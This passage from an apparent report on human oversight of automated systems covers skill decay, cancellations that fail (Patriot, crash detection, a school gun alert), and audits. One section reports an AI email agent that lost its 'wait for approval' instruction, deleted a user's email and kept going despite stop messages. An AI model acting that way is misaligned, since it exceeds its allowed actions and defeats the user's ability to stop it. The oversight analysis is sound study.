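Singh and colleagues model how much practice it takes to keep a skill. A firm decides on the share of work, h, in which people stay actively involved. Workers forget at a rate γ (gamma) in the share they leave to the machine. In the share where they are involved, they learn at a rate φ (phi), but only from the cases in which the machine fails, which happen with probability π (pi). Skill holds steady when learning equals forgetting:

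φπh = γ(1 − h), so h = γ/(φπ + γ)

As failures become rarer, people learn less from each hour of involvement, and the share of work they must stay involved in rises towards 100%. Using rough numbers in the formula, Bauer estimates that people would have to stay involved in 75% of software development work, with a failure rate of 30%, and 92% of radiology work, with a failure rate of 10%. If radiology's failure rate fell to 1% and nothing else changed, the figure would be 99%, and a hospital that followed the formula would save hardly any of its radiologists' time.

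These percentages are much more precise than anyone's knowledge of γ and φ, which Bauer set to plausible orders of magnitude. They also depend on the assumption that people learn nothing from checking a correct output. If people learn half as much from a correct output as from a failure, the requirement for radiology falls from 92% to 67%. Better machines still require more practice, and this relationship disappears only if people learn as much from correct outputs as from failures.

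In *Verification Learning Theory*, Trattner (2026) links attention to skill by treating each check as practice. Trattner argues that people who believe an assistant is always right check less, and so later remember less about how to judge its claims, even if they read a correct explanation every time. So far this has been tested only in simulations. If the theory is right, a lapse in attention does lasting harm, because a clerk who stops checking will be worse at it later.

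In Singh and colleagues' model, a firm whose workers can't easily leave involves them less as the machine becomes more reliable, because it expects to need them less often. Competition for staff can give the firm a reason to keep its better workers involved even if it seldom needs them as a fallback, because workers prefer jobs that build valuable skills.

### After a quiet year

Suppose the wholesaler goes a year without a serious complaint. The manager may credit the program or the clerk, but either way the clerk's hour looks like a good place to save money. The next year, the clerk has to check 800 reminders in the same hour, which leaves 4.5 seconds for each instead of nine. The manager also cuts the refresher course. If that year is quiet too, the manager can make the same argument for further cuts.

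A year without incidents is weak evidence that the check works. If the program makes one serious error every two years on average, the chance of an incident-free year is 90% with a clerk who catches 80% of the errors and 61% with a clerk who catches none. If the manager removed the check, they would probably see no difference by the next budget.

Gan and Gan show that even a far-sighted organisation can end up with overseers who can't do the job. In their model, human reviewers work with an automated checker that is sometimes unavailable, and practice keeps the reviewers sharp but costs money. With the weakest checker, the organisation detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With the best checker, it detects 99.3% while the checker works, but skilled people add so little that the organisation stops paying for routine practice. When that checker fails,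 the organisation detects only 21.5% of errors.

The managers in this model foresee the loss of skill and accept it because the better checker still lowers their expected costs. They also start retraining as soon as the checker fails, and the gap between the two organisations narrows to six percentage points after ten periods. A real manager who mistakes a quiet year for proof of skill would presumably do worse. Promising to retrain people when the need arises gives no protection until the training takes effect. If that takes four periods and people lose 10% of their skill each period, an organisation has to start with 37% more skill than it needs.

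There is little direct evidence of this kind of drift, and Gan and Gan acknowledge that no existing study isolates the link between reduced practice and later detection. The closest evidence comes from aviation. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration responded to a rise in manual handling errors by encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency had limited ability to tell how often pilots did so. In a study of 126 airline pilots, recent practice was a better predictor than total flying experience of how well they flew an approach by hand.

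Caseloads can also grow without anyone deciding that overseers should do less. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rose by about 60%. The number of reviewers more than doubled, so capacity would have seemed to keep up if you counted everyone involved in checking. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide what to accept, rose by only 32%, and their average load went from 11.6 papers to 14.1.

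Some regulators set a minimum amount of practice instead of leaving it entirely to managers. A US airline pilot can't serve on a flight without having made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days. A nuclear reactor operator has to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, and one who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to choose competent, trained overseers, but as Gan and Gan point out, it doesn't specify how they should stay competent once AI does the routine work.

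### When checking less is the right choice

Much of this behaviour may be sensible. Below the checking threshold, a clerk who looks for mistakes is wasting time. Practising a skill that is rarely needed, such as long division in an office with calculators, wastes time too.

Qi and Wang (2026) support this reply with a formal model in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*. Workers divide a limited amount of effort among projects, with help from an AI. As long as they judge the AI accurately, they respond to improvements in it by spending less effort on each project and completing more of them, and total output rises. If they overrate the AI, they cut their effort too much, and over some range improving the AI makes results worse.

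The reply therefore depends on someone knowing the error rate, and a person who stops checking also stops gathering evidence about it. Qi and Wang cite a model by de Véricourt and Gürkan in which people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are. If a clerk hasn't found a mistake since March, the program may be excellent, or the clerk may not have been checking properly.

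Conditions can also change. Suppose only 0.5% of the wholesaler's stock orders are wrong, so the clerk rightly checks none of them. Then a supplier changes its product codes, and 5% are wrong. Checking would now save 15.6 minutes per order. If nobody notices for 20 working days, at 20 orders a day, the wholesaler loses 104 hours. Even once the change is noticed, a clerk who is out of practice and takes twice as long as before to find a mistake can save only 8.7 minutes per order.

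An organisation that expects such changes can insure against them by keeping its people in practice. In Gan and Gan's example, keeping enough skill to detect at least half of all errors whenever the checker fails adds about 15% to total costs for the organisation with the best checker. It adds nothing for the two organisations with weaker checkers, because they already keep that much skill for everyday use.

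Whether an organisation pays for practice depends on how much of the harm from errors it bears. The 15% applies to an organisation that bears all of it. In the same model, an organisation that bears less than about 6% of the harm doesn't pay for any practice, and this threshold falls to about 3% if the checker's failures tend to last a long time. Such an organisation may know the error rate exactly and judge its overseers accurately, and still serve its own interests by letting them forget how to do the job.

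## What happens when a cancellation comes too late or is not acted on?

An alert, well-practised overseer can spot an error and decide to stop it, but still fail because the cancel window has closed or because the cancellation never reaches whoever is about to act. A catch rate based only on the overseer's decisions doesn't capture either problem. In Anthropic's experiment, for example, a refusal counted as a success as soon as the tester made it.

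In the wholesaler's first example, the clerk cancelled half of 200 wrong reminders. If one cancellation in five had arrived too late or got lost, 120 wrong reminders would have reached customers instead of 100. If r is the share of cancellations that take effect, the share of all actions that are wrong and go ahead anyway is:

q(1 − rs)

The four incidents below can't be used to estimate a typical value for r, because people seldom hear about cancellations that worked. But they can help show which condition was missing: notice, time, information, ability, authority, motive, or a stop that takes effect.

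### Two friendly aircraft over Iraq

The Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who first worked on the system in the late 1970s, describes how crews came to rely on the automatic mode.

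During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot units engaged 11 targets, nine of which were ballistic missiles. The other two were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and three aircrew died. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

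Two of the 11 engagements were wrong, an error rate of 18%, but the system very rarely misclassified an aircraft as a missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the 30 days of fighting and about 60 Patriot batteries deployed. If each battery could misclassify each flight once, there were roughly 2.5 million chances for error, and two errors would be fewer than one in a million. The 18% rate was high because there were so few real missiles to shoot at. With 900 missiles instead of nine, the same two mistakes would have given an error rate of about 0.2%.

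The Board judged the missile defence "a substantial success". The Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Other sensors confirmed eight of the interceptions, and the ninth probably worked too. None of the missiles did any damage. The Board conceded that these missiles were fairly slow and didn't break up in flight, as Iraq's Scuds had in 1991. But crews had little warning, and the Patriots had to hit the missiles at high altitude in case they carried chemical weapons.

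The same committee thought the way crews operated the Patriot was a poor match for this war. The protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That would make sense under a heavy missile attack, when people couldn't keep up, but in 2003 there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

The crews had little time and lacked the information to use it well. Friendly aircraft are supposed to identify themselves by answering a coded radio signal, but this system performed very badly, as it had in many earlier exercises. The Board was puzzled that nobody had found the money and will to fix it. Links to other air defence systems were also poor, so a battery could be "very much alone", with only its battalion headquarters to consult and sometimes a weak connection even to that. An operator who doubted a target therefore had a few seconds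 to judge it, mostly from what the Patriot itself displayed, much as the wholesaler's clerk checked reminders against the faulty ledger.

Training and culture made matters worse. Hawley (2007) cites an Army board of inquiry that criticised the training for emphasising rote drills over judgement. Operational tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified targets, but the training didn't cover this. The prevailing culture favoured "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". A crew member who stopped a shot would have been going against both the training and the culture.

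The automatic mode's firing logic came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft to hit. When the Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army's official guidance was not to use the mode in the field. But defending against ballistic missiles required it, and the Army came to rely on it after the Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley warned about the risks in a 1992 paper. More than a decade later, a technical specialist on the inquiry told him that he had predicted everything that went wrong.

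### The order that fired a missile

The second shooting is more instructive because commanders had already added a safeguard. After the loss of the Tornado, they had units put their launchers on standby. The system could still choose targets in automatic mode, but it couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. People now had to approve firing rather than cancel it, which should have given them another chance to check the target.

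Then radar interference produced a false missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for a possible shot. But the battalion's batteries were still in automatic mode, so a missile launched as soon as the first launcher was ready. The missile's own radar seeker searched for a ballistic missile that didn't exist and found the F/A-18.

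The director had approved a shot without knowing it. A single command both prepared the launchers and fired them, and the director either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The standby rule would have worked if everyone had remembered what lifting it would do.

The director still had a chance to abort the missile in flight. The Army's inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for not doing so, because it judged that there was enough evidence by then to show the target was wrong. Hawley thinks this was hindsight, and doubts that the crew ever knew for certain that they had shot at an aircraft. The inquiry's reports are classified, so outsiders can't weigh its evidence. But Hawley's view is plausible, because people who believe a ballistic missile is coming towards them have a strong reason not to abort the interceptor.

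The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, then barred their crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This made another friendly-fire incident much less likely, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission. No more missiles came, so the restriction did no harm. If more had come, it could easily have led to more deaths than it prevented.

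The Defense Science Board recommended a protocol with "more operator oversight and control of major system actions". It also wanted the identification system fixed, better links between air defence systems, and safe corridors for returning aircraft. These other measures might well do more good, because an operator given only more control would still see the same misleading screen. A working identification signal gives the operator a reason to cancel, and a corridor reduces the number of friendly aircraft a battery can mistake for missiles.

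Hawley reports that the Army added oversight to firing decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in training, and taught crews to question the system's identifications. But by 2017 it hadn't made the training much longer, and crews still moved on before they became truly proficient. Similar incidents still occurred in tests of upgraded software, especially when events didn't follow the script. Hawley doubts that anyone can reliably supervise such a system over long, uneventful shifts, and describes a Patriot with a poorly trained crew as "a de facto fully automated system".

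### Skiers who didn't hear the alarm

Crash detection on a phone gives the user complete authority to stop an automatic emergency call, and a cancel option that works. Apple introduced the feature on the iPhone 14 in 2022. When the phone detects what looks like a severe car crash, it sounds an alarm and starts a 20-second countdown. Unless the user cancels, it calls the emergency services and plays a recorded message with its location.

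The phone has to call for help by default, because someone lying unconscious can't press a button. But it may also call when a skier falls, gets up and skis off, because the sudden stop can resemble a crash. The skier may not cancel the call, since the phone is often deep in a pocket.

In December 2022, The Colorado Sun reported that dispatchers in Summit County had received 71 automated crash notifications from four ski areas in a single weekend. None involved an emergency. Pitkin County was getting 15 to 20 such calls a day, Vail about 20, and Grand County 20 to 30. These counts include only the false alarms that nobody cancelled, so they don't show how many skiers cancelled in time. If skiers had cancelled four out of five false alarms, for example, phones in Summit County would have raised 355 in total that weekend.

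Dispatchers heard in the recording that the phone's owner "was in a severe car crash and is not responding". The skiers were indeed not responding, but how strongly that suggests a crash depends on how many unhurt people also fail to respond. The numbers in this table are invented, on the assumption that nobody who needs help cancels the call.

| | On a road | On a ski slope |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms that follow a real emergency | 10% | 0.1% |
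| Unhurt people who miss the countdown | 2% | 20% |
| Calls that are real emergencies | 85% | 0.5% |

When a driver does not cancel within the 20-second countdown, the chance that the alert is a real emergency rises from 10% to 85%, so the dispatcher should take the call very seriously. For skiers, the same countdown filters out most false alarms, but 199 of every 200 remaining calls are false. The countdown can work well for drivers and badly for skiers because the two groups differ in how often an alert is a real emergency and how likely they are to hear the alarm.

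The dispatchers then had to act as a second check. In Summit County, they rang the phone back, and if nobody answered, a deputy asked the ski patrol to check the location. In Pitkin County, they also tried to return every call, but a skier who hadn't heard the alarm often didn't hear the ringing. Grand County screened the calls and didn't ring back unless there was another sign of trouble. That took less work, but an injured skier without one would have got no call back.

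Officials disagreed about how much harm this did. Trina Dummer, who was running Summit County's dispatch centre, said the calls were diverting essential resources from people who needed them. Dispatchers answer emergency calls in the order they arrive, so a false alarm can delay a real one. Grand County's sheriff found the calls time-consuming but said they hadn't affected operations. Dispatchers also couldn't safely ignore all automated calls. That same week, two phones alerted Vail's dispatchers at once, and both owners had been in a real car crash.

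Apple told Pitkin County's dispatch director that it hoped to have a fix in the first quarter of 2023. It also told Summit County's sheriff that an update already completed would reduce the calls, but the sheriff saw no change. In its release notes for two iPhone updates in February and March 2023, Apple listed "optimizations" to crash detection but did not explain them.

It would be better to raise fewer false alarms than to lengthen the countdown or turn the feature off. The phone already uses satellite positioning to detect crashes, so it could, for instance, require stronger evidence of a car crash on a ski run than on a road. A longer countdown would have been a poor remedy because a skier who doesn't notice an alarm for 20 seconds may not notice it for 40, and everyone in a real crash would wait longer for help. Turning the feature off stops the false calls, but a skier who forgets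 to turn it back on loses the protection for the drive home, when it is most likely to be useful.

### The alert that came back

In Baltimore County, Maryland, the people checking a false gun alert got almost everything right, but armed police still came. The county's public schools use Omnilert, software that searches security camera images for objects that look like guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025, it flagged Taki Allen, a student who had been eating Doritos and was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. School staff cancelled the alert within two minutes, and the police arrived 17 minutes after that.

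The company's reviewers look at each image before passing it on, and they forwarded this one. Trained safety staff at the school district then validate or cancel the alert. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains that the safety department calls the police if it validates an alert, and that a cancellation means no further action. As written, this procedure requires approval rather than relying on a veto. Principals and other staff receive the alerts only "for awareness purposes".

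Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner published a detailed account of the findings. That account and the district's timeline together show who knew what and when.

| Time | What happened | Who knew the alert was false |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | The alert went to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the police department | Nobody yet |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a facilitator from the police department reviewed the images and cancelled the alert | These three, and anyone who read the cancellation notice |
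| 7:17 pm | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours | The principal hadn't noticed the cancellation |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon | The officers apparently did not know |
| Later | Police told the principal that they had cleared the school grounds | The principal now noticed the cancellation |

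Omnilert says that everyone who received the alert also received the cancellation, in a statement quoted in WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company after bag of chips* (2026). If so, ten people in the police department had a notice that the alert was false about 15 minutes before their colleagues drew guns on the students. That notice did not inform the officers the precinct sent.

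The principal was also sent the cancellation notice, by text message like the alert itself. The principal opened the alert's link, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The Inspector General found that zooming in on a phone screen could lead someone to overlook the cancellation. The principal also told investigators of trying to call the safety staff, who could have explained that the alert was over if they had answered.

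Four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. They allege that police ordered them to their knees at gunpoint, handcuffed and searched them. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, which summarises the complaint, the principal sent the school officer a screenshot of the original alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation, without checking that the alert was still active. No court has yet ruled on these claims, but the timing matches the district's own account.

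A cancelled alert can easily resurface through a screenshot. The safety staff closed the alert in Omnilert's system, but the picture stayed on the phones of everyone who had received it, with nothing to show that it was out of date. By the time officers set out, the report was of a suspicious person with a weapon. If nobody mentioned that it came from a camera alert, a dispatcher would have had no reason to ask whether the alert was still active.

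Sending alerts to more people makes this sort of mistake more likely, because it takes only one person to restart the response. Suppose each recipient has a 2% chance of missing the cancellation and calling the police, independently of the others. The chance that at least one will call is 6% with three recipients and 26% with 15. But more recipients also make it less likely that everyone overlooks a real gun, so the district has to weigh the two risks. The Inspector General recommended that it review how many people receive the alerts.

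### How likely was a gun?

The principal's decision looks worse given how rarely an alert requires the police. Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?* that the Inspector General found Omnilert's reviewers filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the schools over two years, fewer than 1% required notifying the police. So if the software flagged 10,000 objects, the schools would receive about 400 alerts, and fewer than four would require the police.

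The students allege in their lawsuit that more than 99% of the county's alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that this doesn't quite follow, because some alerts showed replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look. Either way, an unverified alert was very unlikely to mean a real gun. But the software had reportedly given this alert a 90% probability, and a principal who saw that figure, or simply trusted the software, could easily have believed the gun was real.

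Reacting to a small chance of a shooting is reasonable, since a missed gun could lead to many deaths. Omnilert defends its low threshold for raising alerts for this reason. But calling armed officers to a group of teenagers also risks a death, and the principal could have guarded against a shooting by checking with the safety office, which needed only a working phone line and someone to pick up.

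The county pays $560,000 a year, or about $5 per student, for the monitoring service, which includes human review. In its statement, Omnilert apologised to the students and added that the quick cancellation was "exactly why human review matters". That is fair about the review itself, since the three people who made the decision got it right quickly. But nobody who had a copy of the picture was obliged to follow their decision.

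Training may be partly to blame. The district said it had trained administrators in person before switching the system on, but the Inspector General couldn't confirm this because there were no attendance records. The district did have a protocol, under which principals were supposed to work through the central safety office, but the Inspector General found that weaknesses in the procedures let people pass cancelled alerts to the police as possible live threats. The complaint quoted in Griffith (2026), *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*, makes the broader allegation that the district had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts".

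The Inspector General also examined complaints of racial bias and concluded that the software showed none, because it assesses objects rather than people. The software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand and the object in it, rather than to the bag alone. All four students are Black, and Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, asked whether the principal would have called the police on white students. Testing the software can't answer his question, because a person revived the alert.

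The district accepted the recommendations, which included training twice a year and having staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. That should make a cancellation harder to miss, but it wouldn't help if someone had already taken a screenshot of the alert.

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law proposes a stronger safeguard, in which cancellations would go automatically into the police dispatch system, dispatchers would have to verify an alert's status before sending officers, and designated reviewers would have to agree before anyone could override a cancellation. Dispatchers would also tell officers when a call had started with an AI alert. Because dispatchers would check just before officers set out, they could catch a cancelled alert revived by a principal, a school officer or anyone else. This would work only if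 the caller said where the report came from or the dispatcher noticed that the place and time matched a cancelled alert.

### An inbox that kept emptying

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described on X how she had lost control of one.

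Yue said she had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete in her inbox, and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much bigger, and the agent ran short of room for the conversation. Agents commonly handle this by summarizing the earlier part, which is called compaction. Yue said her instruction to wait got lost in the process, and the agent began deleting her email. She messaged it from her phone to stop, but it kept going until she ran to the computer and stopped it there.

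She had nearly everything the Patriot crews and the skiers lacked. She saw the deletions as they happened, knew at once they were wrong, and had every right and reason to stop them. But her messages failed, because a typed "stop" is a request that works only if the agent reads it before its next action and then follows it. Shutting down the program doesn't require the agent to do either. Her phone gave her something close to one of the pseudo-options that Sterz and colleagues describe.

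The approval requirement had the same weakness. Yue's instruction to wait was text in the agent's working memory, so the requirement disappeared when that text was lost. An approval prompt built into the surrounding software would have survived, because the software would refuse to delete anything until the user clicked, whatever the agent remembered. People may well click "yes" too readily, as Anthropic's testers did, but the prompt wouldn't disappear in the middle of a job.

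The damage an agent does after someone decides to stop it equals its speed multiplied by the delay before the stop takes effect. If an agent deletes two emails a second and its user needs a minute to reach the computer, it deletes another 120 emails. With a stop button on the user's phone that takes effect within a second, it deletes at most two. A faster agent has to be stopped sooner to limit the damage. A user who has tried out an agent on a small task may never have learned how long stopping it takes.

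A small trial can also miss the original fault. The test inbox was presumably too small to trigger compaction, so repeating the test would not have revealed the problem.

This is one person's account of one incident, though Yue had little reason to invent a story that embarrassed her, and she called it a rookie mistake. The harm was probably modest, because many email services keep deleted messages for a while. An agent making bank transfers could have done far more damage in the same minute.

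### Notice, time, authority and effect

| | Notice | Time | Authority | Effect of a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, F/A-18 | Crews saw a missile that wasn't there | Very little | Crews could halt a shot or abort it in flight | The standby order held until another order lifted it, and nobody aborted |
| Crash detection | A loud alarm, often muffled by a pocket | 20 seconds | The user had full control | Reliable if the user pressed it in time |
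| School alert | Safety staff saw it at once | 17 minutes between the cancellation and the arrival of the police | Staff could cancel the alert but not a principal's phone call | It closed the alert, and a copy restarted the response |
| Email agent | The user watched it happen | Each deletion took only a moment | The user had full control | Messages failed, and stopping the program at the computer worked |

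More time alone would have helped little. In Baltimore County, the principal called 11 minutes after the cancellation, and the police arrived six minutes later. Another hour would have made no difference unless someone had used it to tell the precinct about the cancellation. More time would have helped the Patriot crews only if they had someone to ask about the target.

In three of the four incidents, someone had put the action on hold, but the hold ended without anyone knowingly deciding that the action should go ahead. Commanders had put the launchers on standby, but the tactical director thought the order only prepared the launchers. Safety staff had cancelled the alert, but the principal didn't know that. Yue had told the agent to wait, but a summary left out the instruction. A stop should therefore last until someone deliberately lifts it, and that person should be able to see what will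 happen next.

Where a stop takes effect also matters, because the closer it is to the harm, the fewer ways there are around it. The standby order was well placed, because a launcher on standby can't fire, whatever the software outputs. The cancellation of the school alert acted much earlier in the chain, on a message that people could copy, and left the dispatcher and the officers free to act. Yue sent messages to the agent, but the computer it ran on and the email account it was using were surer places to stop it.

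In every case somebody had permission to stop the machine, so a policy that only gave an overseer that power would have prevented none of these incidents. A deployer would learn more from a drill in which it stages a false alert, cancels it, and times how long everyone further down the chain takes to stand down. At Kenwood High School, that drill would have had to include the principal, the school's police officer and the precinct, as well as the three people who cancelled the alert.

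## What does a low cancellation rate show?

A deployer that has never run such a drill can still count cancellations. If the wholesaler's clerk cancels 3% of the reminders, the program may be getting the other 97% right, or the clerk may hardly be looking at them.

The cancellation rate is qs + (1 − q)f. If the clerk never cancels a correct reminder, f is zero and the rate is qs, the error rate times the catch rate. The cancellation rate is then 3% both when the program gets 3% of reminders wrong and the clerk catches every error (0.03 × 1), and when the program gets 20% wrong and the clerk catches 15% of the errors (0.20 × 0.15). No wrong reminders go out in the first case, but 170 of every 1,000 reminders are wrong and still go out in the second.

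| Error rate (q) | Catch rate (s) | False-cancel rate (f) | Cancellation rate | Escaped errors per 1,000 reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 0% | 3% | 0 |
| 5% | 60% | 0% | 3% | 20 |
| 20% | 15% | 0% | 3% | 170 |
| 20% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 194 |

The clerk in the last row cancels reminders at random. A trend in the cancellation rate is no easier to interpret than a single figure. The rate would fall from 3% to 1% if the program made a third as many errors, but also if the clerk caught a third as many. The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts is ambiguous in the same way.

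Reviewing the cancelled reminders helps a little. In the last row, a reviewer would find that the clerk was wrong to cancel 80% of them. But in the first three rows, every cancellation is correct and the offices differ only in the reminders that the clerk let through, so a reviewer who looked only at cancellations couldn't tell those offices apart.

### What the clerk never hears about

Complaints may not reveal how many errors escape, because a customer who gets a wrong reminder may ignore it, or complain to a salesperson who never tells the clerk. If one wrong reminder in 50 leads to a complaint that reaches the clerk, the office with 170 escaped errors per 1,000 reminders hears of only three or four, and the manager could easily mistake the program for a very good one.

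The clerk learns even less from cancelling. If the cancelled reminder was correct, the customer pays late or not at all, but some customers do that anyway. A clerk who cancels too often can therefore keep believing that each cancellation prevented a complaint.

De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, prove that a supervisor in a similar position may never find out whether the machine is better than they are. In their example, a machine advises a doctor on whether to perform biopsies, and the doctor doesn't know whether the machine is better or worse than they are at judging this. For each patient, the doctor combines the machine's advice with their own opinion and does the biopsy if it seems likely enough to be needed. A biopsy reveals whether the advice was right, and the doctor updates their trust in the machine using Bayes' rule. Without a biopsy, the doctor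 doesn't find out, so their trust stays the same.

Suppose 20% of patients need a biopsy. A better machine recommends one for 90% of the patients who need it and 10% of those who don't. For a worse machine, the figures are 70% and 30%. The table shows what happens to 1,000 patients if the doctor always follows the advice.

| | Better machine | Worse machine | Does the doctor learn from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
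| Biopsy, and the patient needed it | 180 | 140 | Yes |
| Biopsy, and the patient didn't need it | 80 | 240 | Yes |
| No biopsy, though the patient needed it | 20 | 60 | No |
| No biopsy, and the patient didn't need it | 720 | 560 | No |

Each needed biopsy multiplies the odds that the machine is better by only 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, because a worse machine would also have recommended most of them. Each unneeded biopsy divides the odds by three, because a worse machine causes three times as many. After 180 needed biopsies and 80 unneeded ones, a doctor with the better machine has become steadily less confident in it. Most of the evidence in its favour comes from the 740 patients it advised the doctor to leave alone, and the doctor ignores them.

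Once trust has fallen far enough, the doctor relies on their own opinion again and performs some biopsies that the machine advised against. These show that the machine was usually right, so the doctor goes back to trusting and following it, and the cycle repeats. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that the cycle never ends if few enough patients need the biopsy, which with these numbers means fewer than about 33%. If more than about 65% need it, a doctor may make the opposite mistake and come to trust the worse machine permanently, because most of the biopsies it recommends turn out to be needed.

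People who keep overruling a good machine may look prejudiced against it when they have simply had no chance to learn, according to *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023), a summary from ESMT Berlin, the business school where both researchers work. The same could be true of a clerk who cancels too much. The clerk is worse placed to learn than the doctor, who finds out the truth after every biopsy.

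Qi and Wang attribute the failure partly to a lack of exploration, since the doctor never does a biopsy just to learn something. The wholesaler can explore more easily, for example by phoning a few randomly chosen customers whose reminders the clerk cancelled. In a variant of the model, the doctor decides alone, compares the machine's advice with the result afterwards, and always ends up with the right opinion of the machine. The wholesaler could also copy this in a trial by having the clerk go through some accounts before seeing the program's list.

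### Auditing to find the error rate

An independent auditor estimates q directly by taking a random sample of everything the program proposed, including what the clerk let through, and working out the right answer for each item. Lijo recommends that audits be blind, so the auditor shouldn't know which items the clerk cancelled.

A small audit can distinguish between the two offices from the start of this section. In the bad office, 170 of the 970 reminders sent, or 17.5%, are wrong. If an auditor checks 16 sent reminders and finds no errors, the wholesaler can rule out the bad office with 95% confidence.

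It takes far more work to show that the clerk can safely stop checking. For that, q has to be below the checking threshold, q†. If q were exactly q†, the chance of finding no errors in k random cases would be (1 − q†) to the power k. The wholesaler wants this chance to be at most 5%, which requires:

k ≥ ln 20 / −ln(1 − q†) ≈ 3/q†

For the stock orders, the threshold q† is 0.85%, so the wholesaler needs k = 352 clean cases. If an escaped error cost ten times as much, q† would fall to 0.08% and k would rise to about 3,600.

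Many programs that are good enough would fail this test. One that gets 0.5% of orders wrong has only a 17% chance of getting through 352 audits without a mistake. A program would need an error rate of about 0.06% to have an 80% chance. The wholesaler could decide in advance to allow one mistake, but would then need 558 audits.

The audits also have to be thorough, because an auditor who misses more mistakes has to check more orders to be equally sure of the result. In Lijo's model of searching, a 25-minute check finds 99% of mistakes, and 352 such checks take 147 hours. If the auditor catches only 80% of mistakes, the wholesaler needs 441 clean cases, and if the auditor catches 14%, it needs about 2,500. Suppose the clerk has been spending 8.9 minutes on every order, and the program passes the thorough audit and really does get only 0.5% wrong. Stopping the clerk's checks then saves about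 6.4 minutes per order, after allowing for the extra errors that get through. At 20 orders a day, the time saved matches the time spent on the audit after about 69 working days.

The formula assumes that mistakes occur independently, which is wrong for a program that sometimes misreads the date column and ruins a whole morning's reminders. An auditor could check 352 reminders from one good morning and learn almost nothing about bad mornings. To rule out a 5% share of bad mornings, the auditor needs to check 59 mornings, though one or two reminders from each might be enough.

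### Planting errors to find the catch rate

The wholesaler can measure s by seeding errors. If it adds eight false reminders to each morning's 400, the clerk will see more than 100 of them in 13 mornings. Suppose the clerk catches 15 out of 100, a catch rate of about 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 23%. If the clerk also cancels 3% of the real reminders, all of them correctly, q must be about 3%/15%, or 20%. Given the uncertainty in s, q could be anywhere from 13% to 32%, but it is clearly higher than the 3% cancellation rate. The program must also hold back any seeded reminder the clerk misses, or customers will receive false reminders because of the test.

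Airports in many countries have to do something similar. Software called threat image projection adds stored pictures of guns, knives or bombs to some of the X-ray images of passengers' bags that screeners check. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these added threats. Earlier studies found rates of about 80% to 90%. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum score to retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

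These rates are far higher than the 14% in Anthropic's experiment. Screeners have no other task while they look at a bag, and they know that their scores count. The false images also make threats much more common and give screeners regular feedback. The software was partly designed to do this, because people tend to miss things that rarely appear. The 88% therefore describes screeners who regularly see false threats, and it would probably fall if the airport stopped inserting them. The wholesaler would likewise have to keep planting errors for its measured catch rate to remain valid.

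American airports have had trouble keeping such tests going. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers. Local managers had to review each screener's score every month and retrain anyone below a target. But when some airports got new X-ray machines, software problems left the projection switched off for an extended period. In the 2013 fiscal year, nearly 14% of airports sent no results to the national database, and the TSA had no process for checking that every airport had sent them. After GAO recommended changes, the TSA issued new procedures in October 2016.

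The TSA also tests whole checkpoints by having people try to carry prohibited items through. In 2015 it hired a contractor to repeat these tests at 40 airports where local staff had been running them. Screeners did worse when the contractor ran the tests, so the earlier results probably overstated their performance. TSA officials suspected that local tests were hard to keep secret. At seven of the ten airports GAO contacted, officials said it was difficult to find people the screeners wouldn't recognise. The gap between the local and contractor results narrowed after the TSA discussed the findings with the airports. Managers who will look bad if the overseers fail probably shouldn't run the tests.

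### Paying people to catch them

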